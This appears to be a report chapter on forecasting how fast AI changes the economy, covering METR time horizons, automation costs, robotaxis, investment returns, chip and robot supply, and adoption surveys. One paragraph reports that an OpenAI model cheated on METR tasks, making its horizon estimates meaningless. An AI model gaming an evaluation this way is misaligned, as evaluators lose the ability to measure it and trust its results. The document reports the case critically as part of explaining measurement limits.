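### How often a product has to succeed

The success rate a buyer needs depends on what a failure costs. If we measure everything in working time:

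minimum success rate = 1 − (time the task takes a worker − time spent instructing and checking the AI) ÷ time lost per failure

Suppose a task takes a worker two hours, and instructing and checking the AI takes 20 minutes. If the worker spots every failure and loses two and a half hours redoing the task and clearing up, the AI is worth using if it succeeds at least 33% of the time. If the worker misses the failures and each one takes 80 hours to fix, the AI has to succeed 98% of the time. METR (2026) also gives 98% or more as the success rate required for some tasks where reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify. Liability makes failures more expensive, so buyers should demand a higher success rate.

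Proving a high success rate takes a lot of testing. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing 99% reliability therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. Americans die in road crashes roughly once per 80 million miles driven, so a developer would need 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe. A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 48 years.

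### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons show how much shorter a task has to be for a model to complete it more reliably. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each AI model several times on every task and fits a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Two numbers describe each model's curve: h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls with length. METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as:

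horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table gives recent values from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported them on 6 October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
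| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The horizons at 80% success are four to ten times shorter than those at 50%. The ranking of models can also change. Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%, although the margins of error overlap.

Extrapolating the formula to 98% success gives a horizon of about one minute for Opus 4.6 and eight minutes for Mythos Preview. METR says that fitting horizons at 99% or above would require much larger and better benchmarks, with around 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

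Time horizons have recently doubled about every 129 days, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. The 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon needs between two and three and a half doublings to reach the current 50% horizon. If the trend holds, models will complete tasks of a given length 80% of the time about 9 to 14 months after they first complete them half the time.

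The highest values are the least certain. Only five of the tasks take a human 16 hours or longer, so METR considers measurements above that level unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Models also occasionally fail very easy tasks, which distorts the estimates by flattening the whole curve. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon would have almost doubled.

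Cheating can make the measurement useless. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon came to about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member guesses that horizons on this kind of software task will pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, but doubts that METR can build tasks to measure them.

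METR's choice of tasks matters more to most buyers than any of this. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the times it records for humans are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating software.

### Chained steps and recovery

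Long tasks are harder partly because they contain more steps. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A system that can recover from errors is much more likely to finish the task. If it notices and corrects 90% of its failed steps, each step effectively succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the chance of completing all 100 rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. The 37% figure is therefore too pessimistic for work where a system can detect and undo its errors. This is often possible in software, where a failed test reveals the fault and the programmer can restore the earlier version, but a collision cannot be undone.

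Failures cluster on particular tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model helps only on the tasks with mixed results. But a customer who can recognise the tasks it always completes can hand those over immediately, even if its average success rate looks too low.

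### When automation pays

A reliable system can still cost more than the work it replaces. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled when firms would automate tasks with computer vision, AI that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that a vision system might do, such as checking products for defects, and asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of adapting an existing AI system to that accuracy and running it for five years. They assumed that a firm would automate a task if that cost was less than the pay of the workers who do it.

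Customisation makes up much of the cost. The researchers assumed that a system costs $1.765 million to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, excluding data and computing. The amount of data needed rises steeply with the required accuracy.

The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 and spending about 6% of their work checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Over five years, at a 5% discount rate, those savings are worth about $65,000, but the system would cost at least $2.9 million. On these figures, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even.

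The study found that firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of vision work, measured by pay. Even if data and computing were free and a system cost $165,000 to build, the share would rise only to 49%. If one system could do each task for the whole economy, automation would be cheaper than human labor for 88% of the work, but the researchers doubted that any supplier could win more than a fraction of such a market.

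Falling costs turn this into a timetable:

years to wait = ln(current cost ÷ cost the buyer would accept) ÷ −ln(1 − yearly fall in cost)

The five-person bakery would wait about 5 years if the whole cost fell by 50% a year, 17 years at 20%, and 36 years at 10%. In the study's simulation for all vision work, half became worth automating by 2026 if costs fell by 50% a year, but less than half by 2042 if they fell by 10%. Computing costs were falling by about 22% a year. The total may fall more slowly, because engineers' pay and data may not get cheaper as quickly, and they make up a larger share of the total as computing gets cheaper.

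### What general-purpose models have changed

The study already assumed that firms would start with a general-purpose model and adapt it. Costs fall much further when the model needs no adaptation. Svanberg and colleagues thought that general models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely in vision, partly because the necessary data are private. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs, and no outside developer was likely to have enough pictures of those parts. The researchers expected language models to transfer better between settings, though firms would still need to add specialist knowledge.

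Language and code products have since spread much as one would expect from the shared-system calculation, because one developer can sell the same model to millions of customers. A firm may still have to connect the model to its own systems, but it no longer has to pay to develop a model.

Several of the same researchers have dropped the assumption that a system must completely replace the worker on a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let firms choose how much of each task to automate. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest choice is often to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. They found that about 11% of pay for vision work was worth automating for individual firms, mostly through partial automation. Because this figure comes from a different model,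 it doesn't show that automation has become less attractive since 2024. The result does suggest that a product that assists a worker will usually be worth buying well before one that replaces the worker.

### Driverless taxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry travelled just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and in November 2007 six completed about 60 miles in a mock town with moving traffic.

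Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, and confident forecasts followed. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year.

Google's project became Waymo, which started charging passengers in the Phoenix area in December 2018, usually with an employee at the wheel. It opened a paid driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Brin's forecast was therefore three years too early for one group of suburbs and off by much more for most of the country.

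In August 2023, California let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. That October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, while Waymo continued to expand.

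Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes private. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, and at least 3,600 across the ten largest fleets. By then Compton counted 14 cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company was enlarging five of its service areas within one week in late October.

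*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Given Bloomberg's fleet estimates, that is at most 24 rides per car per day, about the same as Waymo's national average early in the year. Growth therefore seems to have come from adding cars rather than from using each car more. The cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove, so the fare for each occupied mile has to cover almost two miles of driving.

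The table gives a judgement about what mainly caused the delay in each period, though several causes usually overlapped.

| Period | Progress | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | From seven miles of desert to a mock town with traffic | Research |
| 2007–2020 | To paid driverless rides near Phoenix | Research, including years of road tests |
| 2020–2023 | To paid rides at all hours throughout San Francisco | Research on busier streets, then permits |
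| 2023–2024 | Cruise stops while Waymo expands | Incident, for Cruise only |
| 2024–2026 | To 14 cities | Cost and the supply of cars |

Research took the longest, largely because of the slow loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which driving leads to better software and better software allows more driving. By contrast, AlphaZero, a chess program, needed only three hours of games against itself to play better than any human. Driving in the real world also revealed odd failures. Second Thoughts describes Waymo cars honking at one another in the middle of the night after they crowded into a parking lot.

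### Why coding tools were faster

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, previewed its AI assistant Copilot in June 2021 and began selling it to the public a year later. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about half of the professional developers said they used AI tools every day.

An early coding assistant could be wrong often and still be worth buying, because the programmer was already there to check and test its suggestions and lost only a few seconds by rejecting a bad one. A self-driving taxi that still needs a driver to watch the road saves no wages, so Waymo had to reach very high reliability before it had a product. Developers can also test code on thousands of computers at once, while evidence about road safety accumulates only as fast as cars can drive.

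Part of the contrast between coding assistants and driverless taxis arises because the assistants help a worker, while the taxis replace one. Driver-assistance features also went on sale years before driverless taxis. A closer equivalent of a driverless taxi is an AI agent that writes and releases software with nobody checking it, and the quick success of coding assistants is weak evidence about how soon companies will trust such an agent.

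### Estimating the lag

Suppose a company wants AI to do two-hour software tasks, each followed by a 20-minute check. Each failure the check misses takes 80 hours to fix.

1. Required reliability. The earlier formula gives 98%.
2. Current reliability. The company should test the system on at least 150 of its own past tasks, since 3/150 is 2%. Without such a test, the extrapolated 98% horizons are a rough substitute: one minute for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and eight minutes for Mythos Preview in April.
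3. Rate of improvement. Getting from eight minutes to two hours takes about four doublings, and from one minute about seven. At 129 days each, the dates are August 2027 and July 2028. For work with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, the company should add about two years, assuming the same rate of improvement.
4. Cost threshold. If the system costs four times what the company would pay, the wait is two years if costs fall by 50% a year and six if they fall by 20%.

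The product has to pass both tests, so the later date counts. The company should then add time for integration and a trial, unless these can start earlier.

Estimating the rate of improvement is the easiest step to get wrong. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per half a million miles. Suppose that in 2007 a forecaster had generously credited the best driverless cars with 60 miles between crashes. Matching human drivers would have taken 13 doublings of that distance, and nobody in 2007 had the data to know how long each doubling would take. Doubling every six months gives 2014, every nine months gives 2017 (as Brin predicted), and every year gives 2020.

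## Estimating how long financing and manufacture take

A product can be reliable and worth buying for years before there is enough of it to change an economy. Investors first have to pay for factories or data centres, and suppliers then have to build and equip them. Software depends on such investment and construction too, because every chatbot reply uses chips in a data centre.

Investors can supply money quickly. Anthropic both filed its prospectus and listed its shares in November 2026, and the company and its founders raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It is harder to forecast whether investors will keep paying until sales cover the costs. A forecaster can judge this by working out how much revenue the spending requires and by when.

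### The revenue that spending requires

The calculation needs the size of the investment, the life of the assets, the cost of capital (the yearly return investors expect) and the margin, which here means the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff:

revenue needed per year = investment × yearly charge ÷ margin

The yearly charge is the share of the investment that an asset must earn each year to repay the investment with the expected return. For an asset that lasts n years, at a cost of capital r, the charge is r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). For an asset that lasts forever, it is r.

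The best-known estimate is from JPMorgan strategist Aliaga, who wrote in *How is AI being monetized?* (January 2026) that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion a year in revenue, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. Mint reported in late 2025 that AI revenue was about $50 billion a year and that big technology firms would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030.

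In JPMorgan's original wording, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the revenue would have to continue "into perpetuity". A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, so the estimate is consistent with a margin of about 77% on assets that never need replacing. The table shows how much difference it makes that chips do need replacing, at a 10% cost of capital.

| Life of the assets | Revenue needed at a 77% margin | Revenue needed at a 50% margin |
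|---|---|---|
| For ever | $650 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 20 years | $760 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 6 years | $1.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

Data centres combine buildings that last for decades with chips that may be worth running for five or six years, so the answer lies between the first and last rows. JPMorgan may have counted replacement chips as a running cost, but if it did, 77% would be a very optimistic margin.

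If the cost of capital rises from 10% to 12%, the $650 billion becomes $780 billion. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) explains that investment in data centres itself pushes interest rates up, although weaker investment in housing was offsetting the effect.

If sales start late, they have to be larger to repay the investment. An asset that lasts forever but earns nothing for its first two years has to earn 21% more in every later year. After the same delay, a chip with a six-year life has only four years left to repay its cost, so it has to earn 66% more in each of them.

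### When the sales could arrive

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's about $17 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both figures are probably unaudited, because OpenAI's came from an anonymous source and companies do not usually have part-year accounts audited. The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past.

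Together they were earning $108 billion a year at that quarter's rate, a sixth of JPMorgan's $650 billion. This leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI. The time until sales are large enough is:

years to wait = ln(revenue needed ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

If revenue doubles every year, the two companies reach $650 billion in spring 2029. If it grows by 50% a year, they reach it in early 2031. Their combined revenue grew by about 48% in the third quarter, and if that quarterly pace continued, they would reach $650 billion in autumn 2027.

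That pace is unlikely to last. Anthropic's quarterly growth had already slowed to 47%, from more than 140% the quarter before. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as in September and almost 20% below its target. It links the shortfall mainly to a disappointing new model.

Annualised revenue is a recent sales pace scaled up to a year, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) explains. It can mislead. AI shares fell in October after one such figure was corrected, according to Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower than investors believed* (2026). Revenue for a completed quarter is a safer starting point.

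A company also can't repay its financing from revenue if costs absorb all of it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. These losses show that both companies still depend on investors. Serving customers may still be profitable, because some of the spending goes to training future models.

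### How long investors can wait

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). That $70 billion is about what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It also had $112 billion in cash in June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, and has since added the proceeds of its share sale. Anthropic can therefore pay its bills for some time without much growth, but it would need to grow to pay the full $895 billion.

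The largest cloud companies have more money, and their finances give a more useful date, about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan expected their capital spending to reach $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. Their operations would bring in over $900 billion in 2027, roughly $200 billion less than they would spend. JPMorgan also expected AI investment worldwide to total $5.5 trillion through 2030, with $4.1 trillion of debt financing tied to it, according to another Fortune (2026) report. From about 2027, then, the pace of construction depends heavily on whether lenders believe the sales will come.

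By November 2026 some investors had doubts. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares, higher borrowing costs and companies postponing their listings. Even so, Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it first proposed.

Goldman Sachs, another bank, argued for patience a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reports the bank's estimate that AI's productivity gains in the United States would generate about $8 trillion in revenue for the owners of capital, in today's money, and plausibly between $5 trillion and $19 trillion. The bank's analysts added that AI investment was under 1% of American GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms.

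The GDP comparison is out of date. AP's *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat as consumers pay more* (2026) reports that four companies alone expected to invest $720 billion in 2026. That is more than 2% of American GDP, although they spend some of it abroad. The $8 trillion estimate is weak because it covers gains to capital across the whole economy. A bank that cuts its costs with AI may keep most of the benefit, and the company that built the data centre could still fail to repay its lenders.

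### Booms, crashes and what they leave behind

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argued that crashes are a normal part of how major technologies spread. She described five waves, from mechanised factories in the 1770s to computing, which began in 1971. Each wave starts with an installation period of two or three decades, when speculators pay for new industries and infrastructure, often far ahead of demand. After a crash, governments and companies work out new rules and ways of operating. Established businesses then spread the technology through the rest of the economy during a deployment period.

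By Perez's dating, the interval after a crash lasted about two years in Britain after the railway panic of the late 1840s and about 14 years in the United States after 1929. She relied on five cases, which she sorted into periods with hindsight. It is also unclear whether AI starts a sixth wave or belongs to the computing wave, whose crash came in 2000.

A crash can delay AI's effects because lenders stop financing sound projects along with bad ones. A developer who cannot borrow may have to abandon a half-built data centre, and a chip maker that expected the developer's order may postpone a factory. According to Tom's Hardware, JPMorgan worried most about a repeat of the telecommunications boom, when revenue from new fibre-optic cables grew too slowly to justify continued investment.

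But the telecommunications companies' cables stayed in the ground after many of their owners went bankrupt, and later owners used them to carry far more internet traffic. The same could happen with data centres. Someone who buys a data centre for 30% of what it cost to build has the same running costs, but needs only 30% as much operating profit to earn the same return. If running costs take half of the original revenue, the buyer needs about 65% of that revenue and can charge customers less, which might speed up adoption.

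AI chips don't stay useful for as long as cables, which can last for decades. A chip installed in 2026 would still have most of its useful life left after a two-year slump, but almost certainly none after 14 years. The buildings and their connections to the electricity grid would keep their value for longer than the chips.

How long a crash would delay an AI technology depends mostly on what has already been built. If a crash came in 2027, coding assistants could keep running in existing data centres, and customers might pay less for them. But there would be few robot factories for anyone to buy cheaply, so a forecaster should allow for a much longer delay for general-purpose robots.

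### Chips, memory, power and buildings

A data centre can't open until all its main inputs are ready, so its opening date depends on the slowest one. The waits in the table are approximate, and those for chips, memory, power and buildings are rough planning figures, because suppliers' quotes differ widely and can change within months.

| Input | Wait for more supply | What usually binds |
|---|---|---|
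| AI chips | About six months per order if suppliers have spare capacity; three years or more for a new factory | Advanced chip production and packaging |
| Memory chips | Two to three years for a new factory | Factory capacity |
| Power | Two to five years for a large new connection or gas turbine | Grid capacity, transformers and turbines |
| Data centre buildings | One to two and a half years | Power, then electricians and other skilled workers |
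| Robots | 6 to 12 months for a factory in China, two years or more in most Western countries | Precision gearing |

The slower inputs can take years. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the developer of a typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier. Some data centre owners avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing their own generators, but then have to wait for turbines. Local opposition can also delay the start of construction.

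A forecaster can check which input is limiting construction by looking at prices, because buyers bid up whatever is scarcest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary working paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that investment in data centres has climbed sharply and will probably rise further as builders start on projects they have already announced. Prices of direct inputs such as memory chips have jumped enough to raise overall inflation. AI's effects on employment and productivity still appear small. By mid-2026, then, there was much stronger economic evidence that data centres were being built than that AI was transforming the economy.

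Memory prices rose the most. JPMorgan economists estimated that some memory chips would cost up to 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024, according to AP. The Straits Times' *AI has become latest US inflation problem* describes a Baltimore computer business where memory that had sold for $100 cost $300 six months later. In May, American producers were paying 27% more for electronic components than a year earlier.

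Such price increases also make spending grow faster than construction. Suppose memory makes up 20% of a server's cost and its price triples. The server then costs 40% more, so a company that has raised its budget by 40% buys only as many servers as before. Chips or megawatts are therefore a better measure than dollars of how much AI work data centres can do.

Shortages end when new factories open, but central bankers have been unsure how soon that will be. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, expected the pressure on prices to ease as chip makers expanded, according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI's Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, warned that demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply catches up, according to Brown and Irwin's *SF Fed president* (2026).

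Better software can ease the shortage of computing capacity. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, an existing data centre could do nine times as much of the same work after two years. But the shortage would continue if customers used the freed capacity to run larger models on longer tasks, as they may.

### Production ramps and Wright's law

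Manufacturers of a new machine rarely go straight to full output. They build a line, find faults, train workers and wait for their suppliers to expand. A convenient way to describe this ramp is to count doublings of yearly output:

years of growth = log₂(target output ÷ current output) ÷ doublings per year

A manufacturer, or a whole industry, that makes 10,000 robots a year and wants to make 10 million would need to increase output a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. That would take about ten years at one doubling a year and about five years at two.

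Costs usually fall as output grows. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a roughly constant share each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is the general version of this finding:

new cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(doublings of cumulative output)

The learning rate is the share by which cost falls with each doubling. At 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting value, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $11,000. At 10%, it would cost about $35,000, so an error in estimating the learning rate can change which customers can afford one.

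Wright's law depends on the total number of robots ever built, whereas the ramp is measured in robots built per year. Cumulative and annual output double about the same number of times if annual output has already been doubling steadily for some time. If the manufacturer has built only 10,000 robots in its history, doubling annual output every year for the next ten years doubles its cumulative output about 11 times.

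The law describes a pattern without explaining its cause. More production can make a product cheaper, but a cheaper product also attracts more buyers, so the learning rate may exaggerate how far costs would fall if a government ordered more. The cost of raw materials can also limit how far prices fall, and prices can rise for years when an input is scarce, as has happened with memory chips.

### How fast could robot production grow?

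The most detailed public estimate is by Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, for the research group Epoch AI. They suppose that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly become good enough at manual work to create enormous demand, and estimate how many the world could be making each year by the end of 2030. They assume that money is plentiful and that people run the factories.

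| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly output by end of 2030 | Higher estimate for the same date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million (plausible if the supply of parts grows fast) |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million (central estimate) |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million (ambitious but plausible) |

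If the humanoid trend continued, output would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust that figure because the trend started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They assume that growth slows and output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. To reach 1.5–3 million three years later, output would have to double 1 to 1.3 times a year. To reach 5–10 million, it would have to double 1.5 to 2 times a year, which is close to the faster pace in the hypothetical example.

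Production of industrial robot arms suggests how fast manufacturing grows without a surge in demand. Manufacturers made about 570,000 arms in 2025, and at recent growth rates annual production takes eight years to double.

#### The wartime comparison

During the Second World War, car makers converted their factories to build tanks and aircraft. According to Denain and Rivière, American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold, and Soviet tank production went from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable wartime cases, the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to the growth of robot production gives 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, above the 5–10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after looking at factories and parts.

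Other estimates based on the same history are much larger or similar. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* compares cars and robots by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories were half as efficient per kilogram at making robots, they could make about 840 million a year. A commenter on a copy of the essay on the discussion site LessWrong guessed that wartime aircraft production rose tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled annually. Starting from 200,000 humanoids at the end of 2027, that pattern would give 4–8 million a year by the end of 2030.

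Todd's calculation is best read as an upper limit on what car factories could assemble, because a kilogram of car contains few of the parts that a robot needs. Wartime governments could also order companies to switch products and would buy whatever they made, but a warehouse owner will buy a robot only if it saves money. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

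#### Factories, parts and workers

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from the start of construction to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think robot makers in China could do the same in six to nine months if money were not a constraint. Most new plants in Western countries take at least two years. Converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months, so conversion saves more time in the United States than in China.

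Parts are a tighter constraint. A humanoid's joints need reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six. Even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times as many as they made in 2025, but only about 1/1,700 of the number Todd's calculation allows.

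Suppliers can make more reducers, since production doesn't require the clean rooms and nanometre precision of chip factories. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand is intense. But each robot might need three times as many reducers if other makers copied Tesla's current Optimus, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, though warehouse work may not require such hands.

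At several million robots a year, makers could also run short of motors, screws and sensors. Rare-earth magnets, which many robot motors use, are another risk because China makes most of them and restricted exports in 2025. A forecaster who counts only the world's total supply would miss that kind of interruption.

Opinions differ on skilled labour. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. They think most of the factory jobs would need little advanced training, and that companies could provide it during construction. But robot makers would be recruiting at the same time as data centre builders, who already need many electricians. The Straits Times describes an Oklahoma equipment maker with just over 600 employees that was trying to hire up to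 60 more, including welders and machinists.

Official capacity figures tend not to show these problems. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics has a factory in Oregon that can make more than 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière put its actual output at 150 to 500. Low demand may explain much of the gap, but forecasters should still count deliveries rather than capacity.

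All of these estimates would be too low if robots began to build robots, the possibility behind Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*.

#### The delay for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company secures the money at the start of 2028 to convert an American car plant to make warehouse robots, and that it would take a million robots to pick a quarter of all items. Conversion takes most of 2028. If the plant delivers 50,000 robots in 2029 and the industry's deliveries then double every year, the total passes a million in 2033. If they double twice a year, it passes a million at the end of 2031.

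Building a new plant in the United States instead of converting an existing one would delay both dates by at least a year. A slow start caused by a shortage of reducers for the first 50,000 robots would also delay them by at least a year.

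## Estimating adoption

Once suppliers can make enough of a product, its effects depend on how quickly customers adopt it. Surveys of American workplaces in late 2025 put AI adoption anywhere from 12% to 78%, largely because they measured different things. A forecaster therefore has to choose a measure before fitting an adoption curve.

### Four meanings of adoption

Access means someone's employer has AI that they could use at work. Any use means a person or firm has used AI at least once in a recent period. Intensity is how often people use it, or for how much of their work. Reorganised work means a firm has changed who does what, and in what order, to suit AI, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors.

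Most of the figures in the table come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask workers every quarter about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives once, in November 2025. The last two rows come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the survey of workers, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), which reports a Goldman Sachs survey.

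| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Access: workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Any use: workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Any use: firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | December 2025 |
| Intensity: workers who used generative AI daily in the past week | 12% | November 2025 |
| Intensity: working hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
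| Reorganised work: small businesses that have fully integrated AI into their core operations | 15% | August 2026 |

Allen treats the 78% as an upper limit on access, since a firm can adopt AI without giving it to every employee. Only 54% of workers were at firms that used large language models.

The share of workers who use AI at all is growing steadily. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, puts it at 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that Gallup polling in February 2026 found 50% of workers used AI, but only 13% used it daily.

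The growth in intensity came mostly from new users. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of working hours in which it helped rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If users work average hours, AI helped with about 14.5% of each user's hours at the start and 16% at the end. Workers' estimates of the time they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all hours, almost exactly in proportion to the share of workers using AI, which implies that the average user saved no more time than before.

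Reorganised work is the hardest of the four to measure. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had attended its programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users said they had fully integrated it. People who attend a business course are not typical owners, and respondents decided for themselves what "fully integrated" meant. The Census Bureau's evidence is more representative but less direct. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* reports official British figures showing that firms with AI went from 1.4 tools each to 1.6 in three years.

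AI companies can see how their customers use their models. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorts uses of Anthropic's Claude models into automation, where the customer hands over a task, and augmentation, where the customer works through it with the model. Automation accounted for about half of conversations in the Claude app and 77% of business use through the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Companies have to write software to use the API, so API use is better evidence of reorganised work than a chatbot subscription is. However, the data are from 2025 and cover only one developer's customers, so they leave out firms that don't use AI. They also count uses rather than firms, so a firm that uses the model heavily can count for more than many occasional users.

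### Why the measures disagree

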